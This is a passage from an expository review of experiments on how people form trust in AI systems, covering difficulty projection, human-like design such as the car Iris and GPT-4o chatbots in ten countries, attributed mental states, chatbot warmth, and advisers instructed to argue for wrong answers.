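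Dreyfuss and Raux argue that a strange mistake is weak evidence of Dewey's quality. Its matching system doesn't judge the similarity of texts the way a person would, and parents rated most of its answers as very useful. Parents would have good reason to avoid a person who answered a question about car seats with advice on baby food, but Dewey might well follow the same mistake with an excellent answer.

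One weakness of the design is that the two mistakes in each pair differed slightly in usefulness. The median ratings matched, but in all five pairs the average was higher for the more human mistake, by about 0.3 on a five-point scale. Part of the loss of trust may therefore have been a reasonable response to slightly worse answers, although none of the differences was statistically significant on its own and the researchers adjusted for usefulness in their analysis.

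The experiment shows that a good AI can lose users over mistakes that look worse than they are. It does not establish that anyone became worse off, since the alternative to the chatbot was a collection of more than 500 good articles, and a parent who chose them may have found what she needed.

### Generalising from one answer to another

People generalise from only some of an AI's successes and failures. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied when they do so in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They define the "human generalisation function" as what a person believes about an AI's chance of answering one question correctly after seeing how it answered another. Unlike Dreyfuss and Raux, they did not assume that difficulty or ability guides these beliefs.

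Researchers collected 18,972 judgements about pairs of questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles. Respondents first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw a model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs, they left it unchanged. Most people would not, for example, expect a model to be better at arithmetic because it had correctly answered a question about a television sitcom.

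Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the answers they had already collected, and used its predictions to look for more of the question pairs that did change people's minds. The predictions also suggest how people generalise. BERT predicted a 46% chance that someone would revise an estimate after a wrong answer, and a 32% chance after a right one. In one example, it predicted that a correct answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to change what people expected on a complex chemistry question, but that a wrong answer was more likely to. This fits the pattern of difficulty projection, though Vafa and colleagues warn that such readings do not hold for every pair.

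They also show how a more capable model can give its users worse answers. Imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who tries the first model soon learns to use it only for arithmetic, so the answers she gets are all correct. When she sees the second model handle multivariable calculus, she concludes that it can do all maths and gives it single-variable calculus too. If she asks it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong.

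Whether she is worse off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. With 100 questions of each kind, she gets 100 correct answers from the first model, and 200 correct and 100 wrong from the second. If a wrong answer does less harm than a right one does good, she should still prefer the second model. If it does more harm, as bad medical advice might, she was better off with the first model, whose limits she understood.

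Vafa and colleagues looked for this reversal in eight real models. They scored each model by how well people's expectations matched its answers, giving credit when people were confident in right answers or doubted wrong ones. GPT-4 scored best of the eight (0.57 out of 1) for a user willing to rely on a model whenever she thinks it more likely right than wrong. For a user who insists on being 99% sure, it scored worst (0.379), and Alpaca, a small and much weaker model, scored best (0.392).

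The reversal is smaller than it sounds. At the 99% threshold, the formula weights a wrong answer 99 times as heavily as a right one, so the score is close to people's average doubt about the questions a model got wrong. People would therefore have been only slightly more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers than in Alpaca's. Because the formula averages over a model's mistakes, making fewer of them barely improves GPT-4's score. A cautious user could find GPT-4's mistakes slightly harder to spot but still encounter far fewer of them.

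Respondents in the study judged unnamed, hypothetical language models, and no one handed a task to any of these models. The scores use BERT's estimates of what people would have believed for 500 pairs of questions. The arithmetic example proves that a more capable model can serve people worse. The scores suggest that a more capable model's mistakes may also be harder to anticipate, but the models scored are now several generations old.

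### Easy questions that current models still miss

Dreyfuss and Raux do not call difficulty projection an error. For a user who knows little about how an AI works, what people find hard is a natural starting point. Judging the AI separately on every kind of task would eventually be more accurate, but the user would take much longer to learn anything useful. The shortcut works better the more closely an AI's difficulties match those of people, and that match has changed since ChatGPT 3.5 failed a fifth of easy school problems.

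The best recent evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, wrote 544 questions that people can answer with common sense or by looking carefully. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another is what colour the third letter of each word in a neon sign is. The researchers tested 18 models from late 2026 or shortly before.

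On a single attempt, the five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues also grouped the questions into families of four, an original and three close variants, and required models to succeed across repeated attempts and across the variants. By this standard the top five averaged 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Some of the drop is to be expected, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, will be right four times in a row only 89% of the time. When the test required just one success in four attempts, all of the top five scored 100%, which suggests that they can answer the questions but do not do so reliably.

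The figures probably exaggerate how often current models fail on easy questions in general, because the exam's questions, unlike users' everyday requests, were selected for failure. Kelly and colleagues used only questions that at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had failed at least once in four tries. They also selected for "shock value", meaning that a failure had to look absurd in a model capable of much harder things.

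The gap between people and models has nearly closed on text-only questions. Ordinary people at first beat every model on SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, many of them with a trick. Nine people averaged 83.7%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable has since scored 81.9%, a difference that means very little with so few people. The team behind SimpleBench has crossed out its statement that people outperform every model it has tested.

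Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' exam, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. The same generation of models has produced formally verified work on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

A user who judged such a model by its miscounted mugs would underestimate it, but users are now perhaps more likely to expect too much of it, because they will seldom see it fail. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a person who tries ten of these questions has about a 74% chance of seeing no mistakes. Difficulty projection would add to users' confidence, since they would expect anything that can do advanced mathematics to be able to count mugs. Even in 2023, 43% of the forecasts about ChatGPT in Dreyfuss and Raux's first experiment put its chance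 of success at exactly 100%. For current models, a question's dependence on a picture may be a better warning sign than how hard a person would find it.

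## Human-like design and trust, from a named car to chatbots in ten countries

People judge an AI by its manner as well as by its answers. A designer can give the same system a name, a voice and a chatty style, or none of these. Much of the worry about human-like AI rests on the assumption that such features make people trust a system more than they should. Researchers tested part of this assumption on a car years before chatbots became fluent.

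### A car called Iris

In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) randomly assigned 100 people in a driving simulator to one of three cars. Some drove an ordinary car themselves. Others had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter explained its features, suggested when to use them and described what was about to happen. The rest had the same self-driving car, but the experimenters called it Iris and referred to it as female, and a recorded human voice gave the explanations.

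After a six-minute course, participants answered questions about the car on scales from 0 to 10. Four measured how much of a mind they attributed to it, by asking about its intelligence, awareness of its surroundings, foresight and ability to plan a route. Eight measured trust, for example by asking how safe they would feel owning a car like this and how willing they were to give up control to it.

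On a second course, another vehicle pulled out and hit the participant's car. The researchers reasoned that people who trusted their car would stay calmer. They compared participants' heart rates just after the collision with an earlier baseline, and asked 42 students to rate how startled the participants looked on video. They combined the two measures into one, called behavioural trust, although the two were only weakly correlated (0.28).

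| Measure | Ordinary car | Self-driving car | Self-driving car called Iris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind attributed to the car (0–10) | 2.6 | 5.9 | 7.3 |
| Trust, from the questionnaire | −0.60 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Trust, from calmness in the crash | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.39 |
| Blame for the crash | −0.60 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Time spent looking away from the road | 0.1% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Trust and blame scores are scaled so that zero is the average across all participants. The name, gender and voice raised the car's mind rating by 1.4 points. People in the car named Iris were also much calmer in the crash than people in the unnamed self-driving car, and they blamed the car less. But they did not report significantly more trust. Most of the rise in reported trust came from the car's ability to drive itself.

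Being calm in a crash is different from deciding to rely on a car. A recorded voice might soothe people whatever they think of the driving. It also replaced a live experimenter, so the two groups differed in who was talking to them. Time spent looking away from the road is a closer measure of reliance, and it was practically the same for both self-driving cars. But hardly anyone looked away for long, so this measure could not have revealed much.

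Waytz and colleagues also report that how much of a mind people attributed to the car statistically accounted for the car's effect on their trust. This is less informative than it sounds, because asking how well a car anticipates events is close to asking whether it drives well. The analysis also included the ordinary car, which could neither anticipate events nor drive itself.

The experiment could not show over-trust, because the self-driving car performed well and another driver caused the crash. Any extra trust in Iris may have been deserved. The researchers, whose funders included General Motors, were asking how to get people to accept competent technology. They would have needed a car that sometimes drove badly to find out whether a human-like design makes incompetence harder to notice.

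A 2026 experiment, described by its authors on the robotics news site Robohub, did vary competence. Fifty people held conversations and made decisions with Pepper, a humanoid robot that sometimes gave sound advice and sometimes interrupted them or made illogical suggestions. For some participants it gestured, nodded and made eye contact, and for others it stayed motionless. When the expressive robot behaved badly, people's levels of oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, rose. So expressiveness can change how people respond to a machine's mistakes, though oxytocin is not a direct measure of trust.

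### Names, faces and tone

The experiment gave Iris a name, a gender and a voice together, so it could not separate their effects. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) varied three features of a text-based AI adviser independently. Participants saw a human photo or a picture of a computer, the name "David" or the code "bot#15789", and writing that was either human-like or distant and procedural. Writing style had the largest effect on how human the adviser seemed. The photo had a small effect of borderline significance, and the name had no effect on its own. An adviser with a human photo and a human name but machine-like language seemed no more human than one that was machine-like in every respect.

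*A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* pooled experiments that compared how people respond to human and artificial partners. It found no significant difference in trust, either in how people rated their partner or in how they behaved, such as by taking a risk that depended on the partner. If human-likeness in itself made people trust a partner, they should have trusted the humans more. People did see the artificial agents as less competent and less likeable than humans.

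In this respect ratings and behaviour agree, unlike in the car experiment. But the absence of a significant difference does not prove that trust was equal, and machines may have advantages that offset their not being human. For example, someone might expect a program to be more consistent than a stranger. Comparing machines with humans also tests only indirectly what happens when a designer makes the same machine more human-like.

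### Conversations with GPT-4o in ten countries

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, tested this with chatbots on a much larger scale. For the first of two studies, they recruited 1,100 people in ten countries: 200 in the United States and 100 each in Germany, Japan, South Korea, India, Indonesia, Egypt, Nigeria, Mexico and Brazil. Between August and October 2024, each participant chatted with GPT-4o for four to five minutes about everyday subjects such as food, in a language of their country. Participants knew they were talking to a chatbot, and the researchers instructed it not to claim a body, emotions or any other human characteristic.

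Even so, 68% rated it as somewhat or completely human-like and 25% as machine-like. 90% rated it as at least somewhat intelligent, 78% as empathetic and 75% as conscious, and 80% said they would prefer an even more human-like AI in future.

The ratings differed a good deal between countries. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, they averaged 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, but 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Men and women gave similar ratings, as did light and heavy users of AI. Ratings rose with age until about 50, then fell.

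The researchers also asked participants to describe in their own words what made the chatbot seem human or not. Of the participants, 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% how well the chatbot understood their point of view, 23% how fast it replied and 18% its authenticity. These counts include complaints, such as replies that came too quickly for a human. Only 9% mentioned intelligence and 6% empathy, and fewer than one person in 200 mentioned consciousness, morality or a soul.

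The percentages are approximate because an AI model sorted the answers into 38 categories and made some errors. The two human coders who checked its work also often disagreed with each other. But three quarters of participants called the chatbot conscious when a rating scale included the word, while almost nobody mentioned consciousness unprompted, and that gap is far too large for coding errors to explain. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that rating scales can produce high scores for traits that people do not otherwise consider. Some participants may also have taken "conscious" to mean something like "attentive". The 75% figure is therefore not good evidence that most users believe a chatbot has an inner life.

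### Making the chatbot more or less human-like

For the second study, the researchers recruited 2,400 people, 400 each in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. They used the first study's findings to make four versions of the chatbot by varying two sets of features.

| Features | Less human-like version | More human-like version |
|---|---|---|
| Design characteristics | Robot emoji; quick replies at a steady speed; neutral tone | Human emoji; a name ("Alex" or a local equivalent); replies of varying speed and length; informal language and emojis |
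| Conversational sociability | Factual and focused on the task | Warm and empathetic; asks social follow-up questions; adapts its personality to the user's style |

Each participant talked to one of four versions of the chatbot. One version, for example, looked and typed like a machine but was warm, while another was called Alex and stuck to the facts. All four ran on GPT-4o, and every participant knew they were talking to a language model.

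The most human-like version scored 0.386 points higher than the least human-like one on the five-point scale of human-likeness (95% confidence interval from 0.251 to 0.522). Changing only the design characteristics raised the rating by 0.204 points, and changing only sociability raised it by 0.181. These add up to almost exactly the combined effect, so neither set of features seems to have strengthened the other's effect.

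An increase of 0.386 is modest, a little more than half of the 0.69-point gap between the two groups of countries in the first study. This may be partly because GPT-4o is fluent and sociable by default, so even the plainest version was far from machine-like. The researchers varied only its instructions because many companies that build on somebody else's model can change little else.

The most human-like version also scored higher on six of the other nine traits, but not on intelligence, competence or consciousness. This may explain why Alex and Iris had different effects. People rated Iris as better at anticipating events and planning a route, and so as a more capable driver, while Alex seemed friendlier but no more capable. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, too, people expected the AI to solve more problems when it had a name and a human-like logo than when it was presented as a "black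 box".

### Money in the chatbot's hands

The researchers measured trust with three questions and a trust game, which economists use because trusting the other player puts money at risk. Participants received 100 points, which they could exchange for money, and chose how many to send to the chatbot. The researchers tripled that amount, and the game ended after the chatbot decided how much to return.

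A participant who sends 40 points keeps 60, and the chatbot receives 120. If it returns half of them, she finishes with 120 points, 20 more than she started with. If it returns nothing, she finishes with 60. She gains only if the chatbot returns more than a third of what it receives, and she cannot force it to return any. The amount she sends therefore measures how much she trusts it to be fair, although it also depends on how much she likes to gamble.

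People sent the most human-like chatbot almost exactly as much as they sent the least human-like one (p = 0.97). The result is fairly precise because each group had about 600 people. A rough calculation from the published statistics gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.11 to 0.12 standard deviations, which rules out an effect on the scale of the 0.68 standard deviation calming effect that Waytz and colleagues found with Iris. The three trust questions also showed no significant increase across the whole sample.

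Participants sent more messages to the most human-like version of the chatbot, and they wrote more when it wrote more. A company could therefore use such a design to get longer conversations without increasing users' trust.

The experiment gives good evidence that these particular design changes have little effect on trust, but much weaker evidence about whether seeing an AI as human affects trust. The changes raised perceived human-likeness by only about 0.3 standard deviations. If a full standard deviation of human-likeness raised trust by 0.3, the expected increase in trust would be about 0.09 standard deviations, which is within the confidence interval. Participants who saw the chatbot as more human did tend to trust it more, but this is only a correlation, and people who like AI may give it higher ratings for everything.

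The game's instructions may also have weakened any effect. Participants read that nobody knew how the AI made its decisions and that it was motivated to maximise its own points. An AI that cared only about its own points would keep everything, so participants who had just had a warm conversation with Alex had a reason not to let that conversation influence them.

### Does the effect depend on culture?

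Schimmelpfennig and colleagues believe that the averages for the whole sample hide opposite effects in different countries. In Brazil, a more human-like chatbot increased reported trust and made participants more inclined to use it again and to see it as a friend. In Japan, participants whose chatbot had the human-like design without the sociability reported less trust than those with the plainest version, and were less inclined to use it again or see it as a friend. The researchers state that behavioural measures also rose in some groups, but the trust results they single out for Brazil and Japan come from the questionnaire, not the paid game.

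The researchers conclude that risk arises from the interplay between human-like design and culture, rather than from the design itself, and they recommend that rules for AI take account of this. The country results support that conclusion only weakly. Each version of the chatbot had only about 100 users per country, enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations but not a smaller one. Comparing three versions with the plainest one in six countries, on nine measures of trust and engagement, also gives 162 possible comparisons. About eight of these would be statistically significant by chance even if the design had no effect anywhere.

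Finding a significant effect in Brazil but not in Germany would not show that the two countries differ, since the German estimate might be only slightly smaller. With groups of this size, the effects in two countries would have to differ by about 0.4 standard deviations for the difference to be significant. The researchers label the country analyses exploratory and say they do not permit definitive conclusions about particular countries. Because of an upload error, their analysis plan was not registered when they began collecting data, though they report that they followed it.

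According to the paper's summary, the human-like design increased anthropomorphism in all the countries sampled, but the increase was significant only in Brazil, Germany and the United States. If human-like features lowered trust in Japan, they may have done so without making the chatbot seem much more human. Perhaps Japanese participants found slow, informal replies without any warmth irritating or unprofessional.

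Americans can also react badly to human-like behaviour. In the US sample of *CompanionSim* (2026), companion-like behaviour by a chatbot had no significant effect on how human it seemed or on affective trust (trust based on feeling). But when a chatbot made claims about its relationship with the user, people liked it less, found it less human and trusted it less. The direction of the effect may therefore depend on the feature as much as on the country. An experiment that bundles several features, as the six-country study did, cannot easily separate the two.

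By contrast, *Bridging the trust gap*, a meta-analysis of chatbot studies, found that anthropomorphism is more strongly related to trust in Eastern cultures than in Western ones, and less strongly where people are more individualistic. This suggests that a human-like chatbot would gain more trust in Japan than in the United States. People often cite Japan's religious traditions, in which objects can have souls, as a reason to expect the same. Yet Japan was among the countries where people found GPT-4o less human-like.

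*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States, using a simpler trust game and a prisoner's dilemma, both played for money. In the trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses either to give both players 70 points or to take 100 and leave the first player nothing. Each participant played once, with either a human or an AI that the instructions described as being developed to reason like a human.

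Americans cooperated less with the AI than with humans, while people in Japan cooperated equally with both. The first player cooperates by trusting the second, who cooperates by not taking advantage of that trust. Americans felt bad about exploiting a human partner but not a machine, while people in Japan felt much the same about both. Earlier studies that Karpus and colleagues cite found that people exploit machines more even when they expect them to be just as cooperative as humans. The difference between the two countries may therefore reflect how people think they should treat an AI more than how far they trust it.

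Even a reliable difference in trust between countries would not establish a difference in risk, because the extra trust may be warranted. In the trust game, participants who send more points lose more money if the chatbot returns less than a third of what it receives. If it returns more than a third, sending more points earns more money, so cautious participants end up worse off.

People also had little reason to be careful in these conversations, which lasted about four minutes and dealt with harmless subjects, so a mistake by the chatbot would have harmed nobody. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to medical or financial advice or to people in a crisis, and that a voice might have stronger effects than text. They measured trust only right after a single conversation, and a user who talks to the same chatbot every day for months could react differently.

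The trust game measures whether people expect a chatbot to share money with them. Someone who doubts that it will share can still believe everything it says about a drug or a tax rule. To detect over-reliance, researchers have to give people wrong answers and count how often they accept them, as *The Decision to Verify* (2026) does with a warm and a neutral chatbot.

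## Which attributed traits make people follow an AI's advice, even when it is wrong

People can believe that a chatbot reasons without believing that it has feelings. These two beliefs may have different effects on whether people follow its advice, and a single score for human-likeness can obscure that difference.

### Intelligence and feelings

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, measured both kinds of belief and how often people acted on advice. In the summer of 2024, 410 US adults answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw a choice labelled as ChatGPT's and could change their own. These choices actually came from people who had taken the same quiz earlier, which let the researchers control how often the advice was wrong.

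Participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for 20 mental states on a scale from 1 to 100, either before or after the quiz. Ten concerned intelligence, such as memory, planning and reasoning, and ten concerned experience, such as happiness, fear and guilt. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. Participants also rated ChatGPT's capacity for consciousness, and 43% chose the lowest possible rating.

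When the advice contradicted their answer, participants switched 58% of the time. Those who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent switched more often. Among people who attributed almost no feelings to it, an intelligence rating ten points higher was associated with about three percentage points more switching. People who attributed more experience to it, such as feelings, switched less, though this relationship was weaker (p = 0.04).

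People who saw ChatGPT as more conscious did not follow its advice more; the correlation was slightly negative (−0.10). The researchers had planned for 200 participants but kept adding people after an inconclusive result, which makes ordinary p-values less reliable. They therefore also ran a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival hypotheses predict the data. It favoured no correlation over a positive one by roughly 50 to 1.

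Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people take knowledge and memory as signs of accuracy but may expect an emotional system to be volatile or biased. This makes sense for a quiz about populations, but feelings might count in an adviser's favour if the question were how to end a relationship.

Participants who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they did not follow more of it, which a questionnaire alone would not have shown. Reported trust in its advice on this particular quiz, however, did correlate with how often people switched (0.58).

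Following the advice barely changed participants' accuracy, which was 62.7% on their own and 63.1% after the advice. The advice was right 62.5% of the time, about as often as they were, so when the two disagreed, the advice was wrong about half the time. The published averages imply that participants accepted about 60% of the advice that would have corrected a mistake and 57% of the advice that would have introduced one. People who thought highly of ChatGPT's intelligence probably accepted more of both the good and the bad advice.

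The study can't establish that attributing intelligence makes people follow advice, because the researchers measured beliefs without changing them. Users of companion apps such as Replika attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT and also followed its advice less. Some of the negative link between attributing experience to ChatGPT and taking its advice may therefore come from differences between people who use such apps and people who don't.

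The link with intelligence has a different weakness, because asking whether ChatGPT is capable of "knowing" is close to asking whether it knows the populations of countries. The car called Iris raised the same problem, since asking about its foresight was close to asking whether it drove well. The advice itself is less likely to have shaped people's ratings, since participants gave similar ratings of intelligence and experience before and after the quiz.

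### Machine, tool or companion

To find out whether a belief about an AI's mind affects behaviour, researchers have to change the belief. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tried to do this with videos. In November 2024 they randomly divided 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI into four groups. Three groups each watched a video of less than five minutes, and the fourth watched nothing.

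The machine video explained how a language model generates text, and the tool video explained which tasks suit it. The companion video presented the model as a potential social partner with intentions. All three had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and explanation of how models learn from data. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much language models had each of 40 capacities.

| Average rating (1–7) | Companion video | Other three groups |
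|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacities, such as reasoning | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities, such as holding beliefs or having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological capacities, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Overall human-likeness | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each. The increase remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the video had mentioned, so participants were not just repeating what they had heard. The machine and tool videos had no clear effect on these ratings.

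Although the companion video made AI seem to have more of a mind, it produced less trust than the tool video. People who had watched the companion video rated their trust in language models' outputs at 4.31, compared with 4.77 for those who had watched the tool video. The other two groups were in between.

Chen and colleagues measured reliance in an August 2025 follow-up with 604 new participants. After watching the videos, they answered eight obscure factual questions, each with two possible answers, and saw a response to each from a fictitious language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones also contained a contradiction. For example, one response included the claims that people could dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and that diving there was completely banned.

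The companion video again raised the mental capacities people attributed to language models, but it did not noticeably change how often they gave the same answer as Theta. The rate was 77% after the companion video, 75% after the machine video, 74% after the tool video and 76% with no video.

The experiment rules out a large effect but not a small one, because each group's rate in the follow-up was uncertain by about plus or minus five percentage points. Half a point on a seven-point scale corresponds to about nine points on Colombatto and colleagues' 100-point scale. If their result for intelligence were causal and carried over to these questions, a difference of that size would raise reliance by less than three percentage points, and the higher emotional ratings might cancel some of that.

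The machine video had one narrower effect, a larger drop in agreement when Theta contradicted itself. Participants who had watched it agreed with 87% of Theta's consistent answers and 57% of its self-contradictory ones, compared with 85% and 62% across all groups. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of a model as a machine may help people stay vigilant.

But this kind of vigilance does not necessarily make people more accurate. Theta's self-contradictory answers were right as often as its consistent ones, so people who rejected more of them may have rejected good answers as well as bad ones. Participants had little other basis for judging the answers. They agreed with 80% of the wrong answers and 71% of the right ones, perhaps because their own guesses on these topics were often wrong.

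Using Theta also weakened the effect of the companion video. People who rated the cognitive capacities of language models after answering the questions gave them 5.4, compared with 5.8 among those who rated them beforehand. Even a short session with an unreliable system may undo much of such a video's effect on people's beliefs.

### Warmth and competence

The companion video made language models seem better at both thinking and feeling, so its effects on trust are hard to attribute to either. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, varied a chatbot's traits separately. They began with warmth (friendliness and good intentions) and competence (capability), two dimensions on which, according to social psychologists, people judge one another.

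The 115 participants, many of them students in Los Angeles, each had 18 exchanges with a chatbot that ran on Google's Gemini 2.0. For 58 of them, the researchers varied the chatbot's warmth and competence independently, instructing it to show a minimal, medium or maximal level of each. Each participant had two exchanges with each of the nine combinations, then rated that combination. For the other 57, the chatbot varied in the same way in cognitive empathy (understanding what somebody feels) and affective empathy (seeming to share the feeling).

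| Trait raised from minimal to maximal | Change in trust (1–7 scale) | Change in human-likeness (1–7 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | +2.31 | No significant effect |
| Warmth | +0.60 | +1.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.50 | +0.37 |
| Affective empathy | No significant effect | +0.49 |

Competence had by far the largest effect on trust, but it did not make the chatbot seem significantly more human. Warmth made it seem much more human and only a little more trustworthy. This may explain why people did not trust the chatbot Alex with more of their money, since its human-like design made it seem friendlier but no more competent.

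Most of the difference in trust was appropriate, because the researchers had instructed the least competent chatbot to be less capable. The extra trust in a warm chatbot is harder to justify, because being friendly does not make an answer about biology more accurate. Participants also rated the warmest chatbot 0.4 points more competent than the coldest, even though both had the same instructions about competence.

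Raising warmth from minimal to medium produced nearly all of its effect on trust. Going from medium to maximal added only about 0.06 points, which could easily be chance. A cold chatbot may therefore lose trust, but making an already friendly one more effusive probably won't gain much more.

In the warmth and competence group, people who discussed relationships or healthy living rated the chatbot as more human-like than people who discussed biology or history did (4.1 versus 3.3), but their trust ratings did not differ significantly. Each participant discussed only one subject, so this comparison would have missed a modest difference in trust. Kadambi and colleagues also collected only ratings, and nobody had to act on what the chatbot wrote.

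### A friendly chatbot that is wrong half the time

*The Decision to Verify* tested whether warmth makes people accept wrong answers. Its 199 participants answered six factual questions with four options each, for a small reward. Each question came with an answer from a chatbot running on GPT-4.1. Every participant saw three correct and three incorrect chatbot answers, in random order.

About half of the participants were given a neutral chatbot. The rest were given a warm one that provided the same information but praised the question, used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. Participants could question the chatbot, press a button to search the web, or consult any other source. A browser extension recorded which sites they visited.

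The table gives the percentages that the paper's statistical models imply for an average participant and question when the first answer the participant saw was wrong. An odds ratio of 2 means warmth doubled the odds of the outcome, and a ratio of 1 means it had no effect.

| Outcome | Neutral chatbot | Warm chatbot | Odds ratio (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the chatbot when it is wrong | 35% | 53% | 2.1 (1.1 to 3.9) | 0.030 |
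| Agrees with the chatbot when it is right | 75% | 85% | 1.9 (1.0 to 3.8) | 0.057 |
| Chooses the right answer although the chatbot is wrong | 15% | 12% | 0.7 (0.4 to 1.3) | 0.347 |

Warmth roughly doubled the odds of accepting a wrong answer, but the size of this effect is very uncertain. If 35% of people would agree with a neutral chatbot's mistake, the interval around the estimate implies that between 37% and 68% would agree with a warm chatbot's. This was also the only significant effect of warmth in eight statistical models of agreement, accuracy and fact-checking, so the result should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

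Only the effect for wrong answers was statistically significant, so the paper concludes that warmth increases agreement specifically when the chatbot is wrong. But the estimate for correct answers is almost as large and narrowly missed significance. A simpler explanation is that people agreed more with a warm chatbot whether it was right or wrong, which would help them when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two styles (odds ratio 1.2, 95% interval from 0.9 to 1.6).

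When the chatbot was wrong, warmth raised agreement with it by about 18 percentage points but lowered accuracy by only about 3. The drop in accuracy could be smaller because each question had three wrong options. Many people who rejected a neutral chatbot's mistake chose another wrong answer, so some of those persuaded by warmth would probably have been wrong anyway.

Some of the mistakes were also hard to catch. One question was about when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The chatbot wrongly answered 2000, when Estonia created a legal basis for internet access. The correct answer was 2009, when France officially recognised the right. Sources disagree about this, so a participant who chose 2000 may have checked the answer carefully.

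Whether people checked elsewhere depended mainly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 visited none. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check, but the warm style had no detectable effect on checking. People who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate, but those who tended to consult other AI tools were.

The chatbot's perceived ability was more strongly related to agreement than its tone was. For each standard deviation harder that participants thought a question was for the chatbot, their odds of agreeing with it were about 85% lower when it was wrong and 79% lower when it was right. This fits Colombatto and colleagues' finding about intelligence, and again the belief did little to help participants tell good advice from bad. However, participants rated difficulty after answering, so some may have rejected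 the chatbot's answer first and then decided the question was too hard for it.

### Advisers that are always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when an adviser gives only wrong answers. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and stated how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and could change their answers.

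In the first three experiments, undergraduates talked with an adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for an assigned answer. The assigned answers in the first four conversations were all right, all wrong, or half of each. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others did not. The table shows how many adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

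| Fifth question | Feedback? | Adviser right in all four earlier conversations | Right in half | Wrong in all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Participant unsure (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Participant confident and correct (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Participant confident and correct (experiment 3) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

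People who received feedback relied less on a bad adviser, but many still followed it. In the first experiment, 61% followed an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four, compared with the roughly 40% who would have switched by chance. They rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference.

These participants were at least partly aware of the errors. In the second experiment, they estimated that the adviser with a perfect record made incorrect statements less often than the other two, but they followed all three almost equally often.

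Feedback also made people more likely to follow wrong advice. In the third experiment, the final piece of advice was always wrong, and participants had been 95% sure of their own correct answers. Among those who had seen feedback confirm the adviser's first four answers, 67% gave up their own, compared with 38% of those who had received no feedback. Relying on the adviser was reasonable, since it had been right every time until then.

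People relied heavily on the adviser from the first conversation, before it had a track record, and relied on it less after feedback revealed mistakes. Short experiments with an unfamiliar chatbot may therefore underestimate trust less than one might expect.

Confidence in a correct answer gave some protection against false advice. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations, across all four experiments, in which the adviser's record could not have influenced the comparison. When participants were 50% confident in their answer, the AI adviser's false claims were about as persuasive as its true ones. At 90% confidence, true claims were more persuasive by about 17 percentage points. People who enjoyed effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade, but people who rated themselves as experts in a subject were not.

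### What made the advisers persuasive

People followed the adviser partly because it could argue for its answer. In the third experiment, some participants received only a one-line message naming an answer, labelled as coming from an AI assistant. Across all conditions, 17% of them adopted that answer in the final round, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation.

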